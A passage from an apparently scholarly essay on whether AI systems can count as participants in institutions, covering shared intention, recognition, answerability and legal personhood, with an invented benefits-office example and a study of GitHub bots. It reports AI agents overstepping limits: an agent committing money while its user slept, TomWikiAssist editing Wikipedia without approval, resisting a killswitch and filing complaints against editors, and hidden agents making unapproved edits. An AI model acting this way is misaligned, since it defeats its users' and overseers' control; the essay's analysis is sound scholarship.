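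Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends to act on both their intentions, following plans that fit together, and both know all this about each other. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other purple, and neither will adjust, they do not share the intention. Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together also creates obligations. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack walks too fast for her to keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this entitlement by a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone.

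Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies Bratman's conditions to AI agents. Yao argues that current systems form no intention to do something together, have no commitments of the relevant kind and cannot take part in common knowledge. They do imitate some outward signs of cooperation, such as adjusting to feedback and breaking a user's goal into steps, and Yao calls the result a "functional illusion". In one of Yao's cases, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. A human assistant who shared his intention would have had a reason to wake him before committing the money.

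Bryson, Katie Evans and Scott Robbins had earlier objected to calling work with AI collaboration. According to *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a notice of their paper by CASSIS at the University of Bonn, the word implies parties of similar status. A machine may choose the means, but a person always chooses the ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. A caseworker who thinks of the scoring system as a colleague may forget that her employer chose what it optimises.

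Another argument, made in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), is that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack autonomy because of how it acquired those capacities. This argument would still apply if engineers built a system that responded to penalties. However, people do not choose their upbringing either, so a defender has to explain why training a model undermines responsibility when training a civil servant does not.

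The joint-action argument is weaker for institutions than for partnerships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student who is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. The student contributes but cares only about a career and a mortgage. Many caseworkers may feel the same way about welfare policy. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limits his account to small groups in which no one has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet, and excludes an orchestra with a conductor. A benefits office, with its supervisors and managers, is more like the orchestra. If participation required a shared intention of Bratman's kind, some of the human staff would not qualify.

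A defender can reply that the indifferent caseworker still accepted her post, and that her supervisor can hold her to its duties. This reply is good, but it rests on responsibility rather than shared intention. *Robot rights in joint action* (2022) disputes even the claim about partnership. It uses thought experiments to argue that the entitlements Gilbert and others describe can extend to robots without feelings, because people's practices of praise and criticism presuppose those entitlements. Schmitz and Bryson distrust such practices as evidence because they depend on sympathy, which a company can design a product to attract.

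### Corporations, permissions and deposits

Corporations look like a counterexample to the premise about penalties. A company feels no pain and cannot go to prison, yet courts fine companies and the fines change their conduct. Schmitz and Bryson allow at one point that accountability may rest with legal entities instead of individuals. Fines work because they take money from shareholders and threaten managers' bonuses and jobs, and these people then change what the company does. A fine fails when nobody inside the company has anything to lose, as with a shell company that has no assets. A stricter defender could reject the comparison because, as Hakli and Mäkelä point out in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, the standard view denies moral responsibility to collectives as well as to robots.

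Perhaps an institution could give a system something to lose. For example, the benefits office could withdraw the system's permission to decide housing claims after three successful appeals, and the provider could pay a deposit in advance to compensate wronged claimants. The withdrawal would prevent more errors of the same kind, and the deposit would repair some of the harm. Punishing people can also serve these two purposes, and neither depends on whether the system minds the loss.

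Deterrence is harder to replace. The threat of losing the deposit deters the provider, because the money is the provider's. If the system held the money and had been trained to protect the balance, the threat might change its behaviour until somebody retrained it or topped up the account. Schmitz and Bryson can therefore reply that the penalty works only as long as the people who control the system let it. An employee's fear of dismissal can fade, but her manager cannot quickly remove it.

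*Robot Criminals*, which defends criminal liability for some robots, points out that punishment can also censure wrongful conduct, ease the emotional harm to victims and help identify the people at fault. Convicting the robot would not absolve its makers or owners, and sometimes no person is sufficiently to blame for what a robot did. Schmitz and Bryson worry most about that last situation, because convicting the robot could satisfy everyone while the people who designed the arrangement changed nothing.

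The premise holds for systems that their operators can rewrite at will. It does not establish Schmitz and Bryson's broader claim that digital systems can never be moral or legal agents, because someone might one day build a system whose motives nobody could easily alter. They argue that such a system would still be unsuitable for public office. Officials can cooperate and restrain one another because they have roughly equal power and similar motives. A system so expensive that its owners hesitated to alter it would also exist in very few versions, and a bureaucracy needs varied judgment.

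### Variety of judgment among officials

This need for variety is also a reason to doubt some of the uses that Schmitz and Bryson want to allow. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral dispositions correct and complement one another. Some question instructions that others would follow, and a few become whistle-blowers. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh fears that AI systems with identical dispositions would endanger this variety. Schmitz and Bryson think the danger is greater than she describes, because offices may end up with fewer people, and those who remain may be less independent. Such offices would be less able to resist extreme policies, including lawful ones.

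A small calculation shows how numbers matter. Suppose a new instruction tells the benefits office to treat every back payment as regular income, and each official independently has a one-in-ten chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is:

20 caseworkers: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

2 supervisors of an automated system: 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent

Keeping all 20 caseworkers would not be enough if they relied on summaries that never mentioned back payments. They would all miss the problem for the same reason, but the calculation assumes their judgments are independent.

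There is little direct evidence. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* cites concerns that generative AI reduces the diversity of creative work, but writing stories is very different from deciding claims. Variety also has drawbacks. The two unaided officers disagreed on 40 of 1,000 files, so the answers those claimants received would have depended on which officer opened the file, and no claimant benefits from being assigned the stricter officer by chance.

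Schmitz and Bryson reply with their third condition, which excludes systems that weaken stewardship. They want organisations to preserve human diversity and autonomy, and to keep enough staff to absorb a crisis. They also think most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in another. That may be true in general, but a manager cannot tell from it whether a particular system is safe to introduce. The benefits office could compare how often staff questioned instructions before and after it adopted the system. It could also let caseworkers decide claims first and use AI only afterwards, to find similar cases with different outcomes. That would reduce the arbitrary differences and keep the people who might object.

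### Verifying a general-purpose system

Schmitz and Bryson argue that the second condition can be met even if nobody understands how a large model works, because people can check whether a system does its job without knowing its mechanism. If a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, for example, a person can read both and see whether it found them. They believe such checks are always feasible as long as people can read the laws that bureaucracies work from and the decisions they produce.

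Readable outputs are not always easy to check, though. In the invented caseload, summaries led to nine wrong refusals among 1,000 files. If staff read 100 of those files in full, chosen at random, the chance that they miss all nine is:

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (892/992) ≈ 39 per cent

If the same number of errors recurs every month, the chance of finding none in three months of checks falls to about 6 per cent. By then 27 claimants have lost their benefit, and if the provider has replaced the model, the earlier checks may no longer apply. Staff who suspected that summaries dropped qualifying notes could check only the 12 files with such notes and find the problem in a day.

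A general-purpose system makes this harder because it has no fixed list of uses. A model that summarises earnings records well may explain housing law badly. The best reply is that the office only needs to verify the particular use it has in mind. It can approve one version for one task, test it on files that contain awkward notes, and repeat the test after every update. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* likewise recommends layers of safeguards around a model to constrain, validate and monitor its behaviour. It assigns responsibility to the "builders of AI systems" and denies that builders can delegate it to models or share it with models. Microsoft sells such systems, and the phrase leaves unclear how much responsibility falls on a customer that builds its own service on Microsoft's model.

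Schmitz and Bryson require verification within a range that the organisation specifies in advance, not certainty. The benefits office would have to decide how many wrong refusals it can tolerate and how confident it must be of staying below that number. It could do this for a summariser with a fixed task, but not for an assistant that caseworkers may ask anything about any claim, because no set of test files would represent what they might ask. Unless caseworkers can check each answer themselves, the second condition rules out relying on such an assistant to decide claims.

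## The view that recognition by others makes a participant

Even if the office cannot verify a general-purpose assistant, caseworkers may come to treat it almost as a member of staff. They learn which questions it handles well, warn newcomers about its mistakes and plan their day around its answers. On the recognition view, habits like these make a system a participant. Participation is then a social fact, like the fact that everybody asks one particular clerk about housing law. An observer can establish it by watching how people behave, without deciding whether the system has intentions or responds to penalties.

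Companies are the main precedent. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that it was practical for the law to let companies own property, sign contracts and appear in court because people were already bargaining with them, regulating them and holding them to account, and that nobody first had to discover a mind or a soul in the corporation. The paper proposes a similar test for AI. A system functions as an actor when others have to arrange their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions or actions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it.

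Their test excludes markets, although prices affect almost everyone. A price emerges from the choices of many buyers and sellers, so there is no single decision to contest. An AI system has identifiable boundaries and produces separate outputs, so a claimant can dispute a particular score. The test probably also excludes the compass on Hutchins's ship, because no sailor treats a reading as a decision.

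An AI system probably doesn't have to be hard to override to count as a participant. Being hard to override is a sign of power, and a participant may have very little power. For example, a supervisor can easily override a trainee caseworker, but the trainee still takes part in the office's work.

### A stable name

*When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) makes the recognition view more precise and tests it on software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software in public. A contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and others comment on it, approve it or ask for revisions before someone merges it into the project. Bots do these things too, under their own usernames. Dependabot, the most common bot in the study, proposes updates to the outside software that a project relies on.

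Shi and Gong distinguish an agent from a tool in two ways. An agent acts visibly in the space where the group works, while a tool stays inside one person's workflow. An agent also has an addressable identity, a stable name that other people use and can refer to later. A programmer who complains that "Dependabot is opening another duplicate PR again" uses the name to connect the new duplicate with earlier ones. Such remarks become part of the shared record, where group members can see who did what, to whom and with what result. People form expectations of the bot from that record, so the bot needs no memory of its own.

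Naming the AI system would have helped the benefits office notice that its summaries dropped qualifying notes. If summaries appear in the files without a source, each caseworker who finds a note missing may think they overlooked something. If every summary carries the system's name and version, the third person to find a note missing can tell colleagues that the summariser has done it again. The version matters because the provider may replace the model and keep the name, and what staff have learned would then be out of date.

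### How hard the system is to remove

A system has what Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call "infrastructural embeddedness" when it has become so central to an institution that removing or replacing it would be very disruptive. This happens gradually, as managers redesign procedures around the system's outputs, staff become skilled at working with it, and technicians build other software that depends on it. When the system grows old, people find it easier to improve it than to imagine doing the work without it.

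The benefits office could estimate its own dependence. Suppose 20 caseworkers once decided all 1,000 monthly claims, 50 each. Under use D the system decides 600 routine claims, and as people leave, the office shrinks to eight caseworkers for the other 400. If the office then switches the system off and each caseworker still decides 50 claims:

claims left undecided each month = 1,000 − (8 × 50) = 600

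After three months, 1,800 claims are waiting. Withdrawing the system's permission after successful appeals would now hurt claimants more than anyone else, although it had looked like a workable substitute for a penalty.

A system can be embedded in an institution without people recognising it as a participant. An old payroll database may be harder to remove than any AI system, but nobody in the office argues with it or asks why it reached a conclusion. Embeddedness is therefore better evidence of how much a recognised system matters than of whether people recognise it.

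### Degrees and kinds of social agency

Many philosophers would object that a bot cannot take part in anything because it is not an agent. They reserve agency for beings that act on intentions or for reasons. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, reply that this imposes a single threshold on what are really several separate capacities. They adopt three minimal conditions from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which even very simple biological systems can meet:

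- the agent is an individual, distinguishable from its surroundings;
- it is a source of activity and can adjust its own relation to those surroundings;
- it regulates this activity by some norm or rule.

A gliding bird passes the test because it corrects its path with small movements, while a cloud fails because outside forces and its own physical make-up determine where it goes. Symons and Abumusab argue that a chatbot also passes within conversation, because it is a distinguishable party to the exchange and adjusts its replies within built-in constraints and conversational norms.

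Agency also comes in different kinds, so a car's autopilot may handle a motorway well and still have almost no social agency. Pedestrians on a narrow street in Lisbon may expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance through, which would alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. Symons and Abumusab expected autopilots to have difficulty with such conventions.

This approach helps the recognition view because participation no longer has to be all or nothing. A system could take part in the office's correspondence but not in its policy. But Symons and Abumusab deny that users' perceptions can settle whether a chatbot is an agent. People attribute too much agency to things that talk, and developers exploit this tendency to win people's trust. A defender of the recognition view can accept this by separating agency, which is a capacity, from participation, which is a position among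 other people. For example, someone may be able to judge benefit claims without having any part in the office.

Symons and Abumusab also observe that a chatbot described as an assistant does not hold an assistant's position in a human hierarchy, because its rank is fictional. This point is harder to answer, since an institution consists largely of such positions.

### What happened when 2,991 projects adopted a bot

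Shi and Gong compared two expectations about how a bot affects a group. If it takes over routine work, people have fewer reasons to deal with one another, and the group's organisation may weaken. Alternatively, the bot may give people something stable to organise around, as a reliable participant with a name.

The study sampled 3,000 public projects that adopted their first bot between 2016 and 2025. It excluded nine with unusable or missing data and followed the other 2,991 month by month, from two years before adoption to two years after. A bot counted as adopted in a given month if it was active that month and in at least two of the next six. In 78 per cent of the projects the bot did routine technical work. In 20 per cent it made decisions about contributions, such as merging those that met set criteria, and in 2 per cent it greeted newcomers or managed discussions.

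To measure overlap among human contributors, Shi and Gong compared the people active in a given month with those active in the previous three months. They divided the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. If Ana, Ben and Carla are active in June, and Ana, Ben, Dev and Eli were active in the spring, the result is 2/5, or 0.4. They averaged this with the share of contributors who were still active three months later. They excluded bots, so a busy bot cannot raise the score by itself.

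They measured conflict by counting chains of at least two overwrites within 30 days, where an overwrite means a contributor changing lines of code that a different contributor recently changed. They divided the count by active contributor-months, so a person active all year counts as twelve. They then averaged this rate for the years before and after adoption.

| Measure | Year before | Year after |
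|---|---:|---:|
| Overlap among human contributors (0 to 1) | 0.224 | 0.400 |
| Conflict chains per active contributor-month | 0.642 | 0.229 |
| Share of comments mentioning bots or automation that name a particular bot | 0.030 | 0.112 |

Shi and Gong define the naming figure, one in nine, as a share of the comments that mention bots or automation, though at one point they write as if it were a share of all comments. Some increase in naming was inevitable after a bot arrived, because there was little to name before. Taken at face value, the figure also means that most comments about bots named none of them, so it is rather weak support for the idea that contributors see bots as individuals.

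Much of the change came in the month of adoption, when the conflict rate was 18 per cent lower than in the month before and overlap jumped. Shi and Gong rely heavily on this timing, because a project that was merely maturing would change gradually. Adoption dates are also spread over a decade, so no single change at GitHub could explain the pattern.

Shi and Gong also tested how bots might be connected with conflict. Projects in which bots appeared in more discussions had fewer conflict chains. This association almost disappeared, with the coefficient moving from −0.354 to −0.015, when they controlled for overlap among people and for how far contributors specialised in particular kinds of review. They conclude that bots are associated with less conflict because people organise their work differently around them. They would have expected the association to survive these controls if bots had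 reduced conflict directly, by doing the work that people used to clash over. They concede that automation may instead have left people with tasks on which they were less likely to clash.

The study does not establish that bots caused any of this, because every project in the sample adopted one, which leaves no comparison group. Conflict had also been rising before adoption. Maintainers may turn to a bot when conflict is at its worst, and such periods often end on their own. Shi and Gong reply that conflict fell below its earlier level and stayed there. But a project might also appoint a new maintainer or rewrite its rules in the month it installs a bot, and their method cannot separate the effects of those changes from the bot's.

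The rise in overlap may be overstated too. Shi and Gong could calculate a conflict rate for only 2,383 projects in the year before adoption, against 2,868 in the year after, probably because the others had no active human contributors. If those idle projects scored zero for overlap, the rise without them would be from about 0.28 to 0.42 instead of from 0.224 to 0.400, which is still substantial.

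Projects whose bots addressed particular people had fewer conflict chains, but a project scored high on addressing people largely because it had installed Mergify, whose message templates mention reviewers by name. This also makes the bots look less like colleagues, since the supplier, rather than the group, had chosen how the bot addressed people.

In an earlier study, Mairieli Wessel and colleagues (2022) reported that code-review bots shortened the time it took to merge pull requests but also reduced human communication on them. Shi and Gong call this the most rigorous causal study to date. Both findings can be true, because people may exchange fewer messages and still work with the same colleagues month after month. But overlap is a limited measure of how well a group works together. If caseworkers stopped asking one another about difficult files, their overlap would still be perfect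 as long as nobody resigned.

It is uncertain whether this applies to agents built on language models, because the bots in the study follow rules, fill in templates and hold no conversations. Shi and Gong conjecture that a system's stability and addressability matter more than its intelligence. Researchers could test this on the coding agents that now open pull requests in hundreds of thousands of GitHub repositories. These agents may fall short on predictability, since a language model can handle the same request differently at different times.

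The evidence on assistants that work out of sight is less favourable. In a 2024 study of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to individual programmers, Fangchen Song, Ashish Agarwal and Wen Wen found that it raised individual output but made projects harder to coordinate. Shi and Gong take this finding as support for their emphasis on visibility. The finding is equally evidence that a system can change how a group works even if nobody addresses it.

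### Admission under conditions at Wikipedia

A GitHub project can start using a bot as soon as a maintainer installs it, but the English Wikipedia has a formal process for admitting bots. A 2024 version of its bot policy requires bots to be harmless and useful, have approval, use separate accounts and have responsible operators. Trusted editors in the Bot Approvals Group check requests for technical soundness and quality. A bot's account should normally have the word "bot" in its name or describe its task, and should make clear who runs it.

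These conditions are meant to create recognition. The separate account gives the bot an identity other editors can address and keeps its edits apart from its operator's. Approval means someone other than the operator has looked at what the bot will do, and the operator's name gives other editors a person to complain to.

Wikipedia editors are much stricter about text from language models. In March 2026 they adopted a guideline that bars such text from new and existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The previous guideline had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest edits to their own writing, and may accept some after human review if the model adds no content of its own. Translation is also still allowed (Semafor, 2026, *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles*).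 In June the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales described fabricated output as still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

On Wikipedia, an autonomous AI agent needs approval like any other automated editor, and even with approval it could not write articles. A simple program that corrects spelling can have a recognised place there that a far more capable system lacks.

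Wikipedia had already enforced its approval rule against one agent, TomWikiAssist. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent, run by the technology executive Bryan Jacobs, began editing in the first week of March and researched and wrote new articles autonomously. According to the agent's blog, as reported by Gizmodo, it was instructed to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. Editors asked whether its owner had told it to edit. One tried and failed to stop it with a "killswitch" meant to halt any agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Wikipedia then blocked the agent for creating articles without approval. The agent published posts criticising the editors involved. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it also filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

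Judged only by how people behaved, TomWikiAssist took part in Wikipedia. It had a stable name, it made a formal complaint, and editors questioned it and changed what they were doing because of it. Yet Wikipedia had given it no role and removed it. The case shows the difference between two situations that the recognition view tends to conflate. People may respond to a system only because it is there, as they would to an intruder, or an institution may give it a role whose limits anyone can look up. An office deciding whether to rely on a system's work has good reason to insist on a defined role.

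### Polite users and hidden systems

People treat machines socially with little prompting. Shi and Gong cite Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who reported in 2000 that people apply social norms to machines that have a name, take turns or behave consistently. People can do this without being deceived. Symons and Abumusab describe someone who told a therapy chatbot that they knew it was not real, then sent it photographs of a family trip to Disneyland and thanked it. If such treatment were enough to make a machine a participant, a supplier could make its product one by giving it a first name and a friendly manner.

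A defender can answer by counting conduct as recognition only if it puts something at risk. A caseworker who thanks the system risks nothing, but a manager who drops a second check because the system has a good record is relying on it, and claimants will be harmed if she is wrong. The office could test for such reliance by switching the system off for a week to see whether people have to reorganise their work or merely miss the conversation. For software projects, Shi and Gong similarly suggest studying what happens to a group after a supplier withdraws its bot.

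Hidden systems are a more serious problem, because no stricter test of recognition will include them. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by AI agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the edits were not on pages general readers see. It adds that the agents tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and that their heavy traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data. Holt's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026) quotes the foundation as "deeply concerned" about such agents. The foundation made the connection public only after an investigation, some five months after the outage. By contrast, editors could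 question TomWikiAssist and block it under its own name.

In the benefits office, a caseworker who thinks a colleague wrote the summaries forms no expectations of the AI summariser. On the recognition view, the summariser then does not participate, even though nine claimants lost their benefit because of it. A chatty assistant that everyone greets but does not rely on would come closer to qualifying. A defender can accept this and say that recognition explains how people organise themselves around a system, while influence is a separate matter. That position is consistent, but it means that recognition cannot be the basis for deciding which systems need safeguards. If the law made recognition the test, an organisation could escape its duties by concealing the system. It makes more sense to start from influence and require an office to label any system that changes its decisions, so that staff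 and claimants can recognise it.

### The four uses again

In use A, the system corrects letters and leaves almost nothing in the shared record. The caseworker accepts a few changes and sends the letter, and nobody has a reason to address the system or form expectations of it.

In Use B, summarising files, whether the system counts as a participant depends on how its summaries are labelled and how staff read them. An unmarked summary is just another page in the file. If the summary carries the system's name and staff have learned to look for the notes the system tends to leave out, the system has some part in the office's work, even though it recommends nothing.

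Use C, recommending outcomes, is likely to qualify as participation. Caseworkers see a recommendation in every file and learn where the system is too strict, and a supervisor may ask them why they departed from a recommendation. A bare score in a spreadsheet would probably receive less of this recognition, even if it changed as many outcomes.

In use D, deciding routine claims, whether the system counts as a participant depends on whose recognition matters. Managers send claims to the system, caseworkers take over the ones it cannot decide, and the office may no longer be able to manage without it. The claimant receives a letter from the office and appeals against the office's decision. Unless the letter names the system, she may not learn that no caseworker read her file, and she cannot recognise a system she does not know about.

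## The view that full participation requires answerability

On the answerability view, a full participant gives reasons to those entitled to ask for them, revises those reasons when someone shows that they are wrong, and bears consequences. If the refusal letter in use D named the system, the claimant would know what had decided her claim, but she still could not ask it why it ignored the back payment, persuade it to look again, or expect it to bear any consequences for the mistake.

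Bovens treated participation and accountability as separate, so this view needs an argument for linking them. The best one is that members of an institution use one another's work without redoing it, which is reasonable only if they can go back to whoever did it to get mistakes corrected. A caseworker who doubts a colleague's note about March earnings can ask the colleague. If the note came from something that cannot answer, she has to redo the work or take it on trust, and whoever signs the letter carries the risk of a mistake.

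Jurors are an awkward case for this argument because they are plainly full participants in a trial, yet an English jury gives no reasons for its verdict and nobody may punish jurors for reaching it. A defender can reply that the law deliberately excuses jurors from answering for their verdicts and protects defendants in other ways, such as requiring most of the jurors to agree and allowing appeals. This is a fair reply, but it implies that an institution could in principle excuse an AI system too, by building similar protections around it.

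### What an accountable agent would need

Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need to take part in accountability. They offer a research agenda and do not claim that current systems can do all this. In their invented example, robots from several countries help after an earthquake. A robot carrying supplies takes a different route to give way to one rescuing casualties, and meets an obstacle missing from its map. The delivery is hours late and the wounded get worse. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow a request only if the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots.

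For this exchange to work, the robot must first know what it has to account for, to whom, and by what standard. The standard is rarely perfection. If a taxi driver estimates that the trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes and it takes 25, the passenger has no complaint, even if 20 was possible. Bad luck can also excuse a failure. If a city built its drains for the worst storm in 20 years and the worst storm in 100 years floods the streets, the city has a defence, provided that other cities build to the same standard.

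Programmers can already give agents some of this knowledge. Cranefield and Oren describe work by Matteo Baldoni and colleagues, who added explicit accountability agreements to an existing agent platform. Each agreement records who owes an account to whom, about which task, and when the other party may ask for it. This is good evidence that the approach works when designers fix the tasks and the form of the accounts in advance, but it provides little evidence about agents that deal with strangers who have different goals and expectations.

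The robot also needs a record of what it did. Cranefield and Oren call this record a "trace", which includes the relevant facts at each decision point, the options considered, the choice made with its justification, and the result. Ordinary software can log inputs, outputs and actions, but deciding beforehand what a forum will consider relevant is much harder. If the benefits office stored only the finished summaries, the tribunal could not tell whether the summariser had dropped the note about the back payment or never received it. Storing everything creates a privacy problem when one agent works on many people's cases.

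An agent giving an account should select from its trace, because handing over the entire record would leave a human forum to do the analysis. It should offer a short answer, then add detail in response to further questions, including ones about what it would have done in other circumstances. Language models handle the conversational part well, and Cranefield and Oren suggest them as advisers in such debates, subject to research on reducing fabricated answers. But a fluent answer may be untrue. A model asked in June about a recommendation from March can only make up a plausible reason if it doesn't have the March file. The office can check some explanations by experiment. If the system attributes a refusal to the claimant's income, staff can lower the income in a copy of the file and run it again. If the system still recommends refusal, income alone did not determine the result.

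Accountable agents would also demand accounts from others. TomWikiAssist did something like this when it filed a conduct complaint against human editors on Wikipedia, so AI agents can already write complaints. They would also need to judge when to complain. Cranefield and Oren expect an agent to weigh the benefit of an inquiry against its burden. A passenger whose taxi arrives a minute late may reasonably let it go, unless the delay made her miss an expensive flight. An agent that can write a complaint in seconds bears almost none of the burden, which falls mostly on the people who have to respond.

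Finally, an accountable agent has to change its conduct, as the agent in the earthquake example does when it adopts a new rule from the operator. Developers can change a current system's instructions or retrain it, but a correction that a caseworker types into one conversation may not affect the next one unless the software stores it. Changes can also do damage. The operator had told the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance checks, and several later stopped working. A supervisor then found that the operator had not consulted a technician, and the operator had to answer for the system's failure.

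### How a company can answer without a single mind

People question companies, criticise them and hold them responsible, even though a company has no mind apart from those of its people. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List uses such organisations as a model for AI. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and a capacity to act on both. Economists explain firms in these terms, and international relations scholars do the same for countries. List argues that if people cannot explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have provisional grounds to believe it is one. A random crowd of pedestrians fails this test because treating it as an agent does not help explain its behaviour.

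List points to formal results against the view that a group's decision is merely the sum of its members' opinions. In an invented example that illustrates these results, a panel of three officers decides whether a claimant meets three conditions, all of which the law requires. The officers vote on each condition separately, and the panel grants the claim if all three conditions pass.

| | Income low enough | Lives in the district | Available for work | Would grant the claim |
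|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Panel, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel grants the claim although every officer would have refused it. Someone who asks why can get the coherent answer that a majority found each condition satisfied, but that answer does not describe any officer's own view of the claim.

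List thinks that blaming only individuals can leave a responsibility gap. His example, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the legal proceedings held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Treating the company as responsible would have filled the gap, and people would still answer for what they did as its managers, owners or founders.

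List acknowledges that something isn't responsible merely because blaming it would fill a gap in responsibility. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which no person is to blame, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. On his account, a responsible agent must be able to judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgment, have access to the information it needs, and control its choice. Well-run companies can meet these conditions, for example through ethics committees and compliance departments. They are then what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that others can challenge them with moral reasons and receive reasons in return.

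If a company can respond to reasons through meetings and votes, nothing obvious prevents a machine, in principle, from doing so through electronics. List does not claim that conversable AI systems already exist, and he accepts that a company may be conversable only because its members are. An AI system has no human members, so it would need some other mechanism to be conversable.

A system that yields to pressure is also easy to mistake for one that responds to reasons. Suppose the benefits office collects 100 refusals by its system, of which 50 are correct and 50 are wrong because the system overlooked a note. Staff point out the note in each wrong refusal, and the system reverses 45 of them. But if staff object to the 50 correct refusals without giving any reason and the system reverses 40, it is mostly yielding to pressure. A conversable system would reverse a refusal when staff pointed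 out a note it had overlooked, but not when they merely insisted.

The comparison between companies and AI systems is weakest on penalties. People make up a company, but they only design and operate an AI system. List thinks this makes it easier to regard the system as a separate agent, since its actions do not consist of human actions. This separation also makes the system harder to sanction, because a fine on it affects no one unless the law connects the system to someone with something to lose. A fine on a company, by contrast, affects people who can change the company.

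### Legal personhood in parts

A legal system could connect participation to answerability by giving an AI system a few of a person's legal duties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies put together for practical purposes. Lawmakers can therefore separate its parts. An AI system might be able to sign contracts and pay damages even if it has no vote and nobody believes it is conscious.

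Leibo and colleagues use the merchant ship as their model. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and sell it if the owner does not appear. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. If it then caused harm, no responsible person could be found, but a court could still seize the agent's funds or stop its software.

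Leibo and colleagues think a simpler rule, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, would fail when the sponsor has died or cannot be traced. Even a known owner, they think, may deny having controlled or foreseen what the agent did. For agents with an owner, they look to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. The modern version would be a deposit or insurance for each agent.

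Sanctions work only if the agent cannot escape them. A sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and open a new account, whereas a person cannot easily acquire a new body and past. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to be registered, which could take two forms. One gives each agent a permanent identity and a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct. The other lets an agent operate only within a network of supervisors and peers, who may also be sanctioned, though more lightly, if they fail to watch it.

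The ship is a better target for legal action than software because it is valuable and nobody can copy it quickly, so its owner has a reason to come to court. A court could usefully take an AI agent's money and registration, but it could freeze both without calling the agent a person. Leibo and colleagues also rely on the companies that supply the underlying models to check credentials and refuse service to sanctioned agents. Those companies are few and identifiable, and regulators can give them orders directly. The case for personhood is therefore strongest for agents whose owners nobody can find, and weak for a system used by the benefits office, which is easy to find.

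### The fear that people will shed responsibility

In 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission explore giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. List cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that manufacturers were merely trying to absolve themselves of responsibility. List replies that legal personhood for AI would no more excuse its makers and operators than corporate personhood excuses directors and managers.

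Company law offers less comfort than this reply suggests, because limited liability is one of the main reasons people form companies. The *peculium* had the same attraction for slave owners. Suppose the benefits office's summariser were a legal person with a deposit of €50,000, and that the 27 claimants who lost their benefit over three months were each owed €3,000:

27 × €3,000 = €81,000

€81,000 − €50,000 = €31,000 unpaid

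If the deposit caps the office's liability, the claimants bear the €31,000 shortfall, and personhood has the effect Sharkey feared. If the office must pay the shortfall, its duty to pay protects the claimants, and the summariser's personhood adds little. In either case, as with any settlement, nobody would have to explain the refusals.

List would grant AI systems legal rights only where this serves humans and perhaps other creatures that matter in themselves, and he suspects that it does not while the systems have limited autonomy. Some American legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI altogether. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and forbidding them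 to own property or serve as company officers. Such laws prevent people from using a system's personhood to avoid responsibility, but they do not by themselves ensure that a claimant gets an explanation, since an office can blame "the algorithm" whether or not the algorithm is a legal person.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

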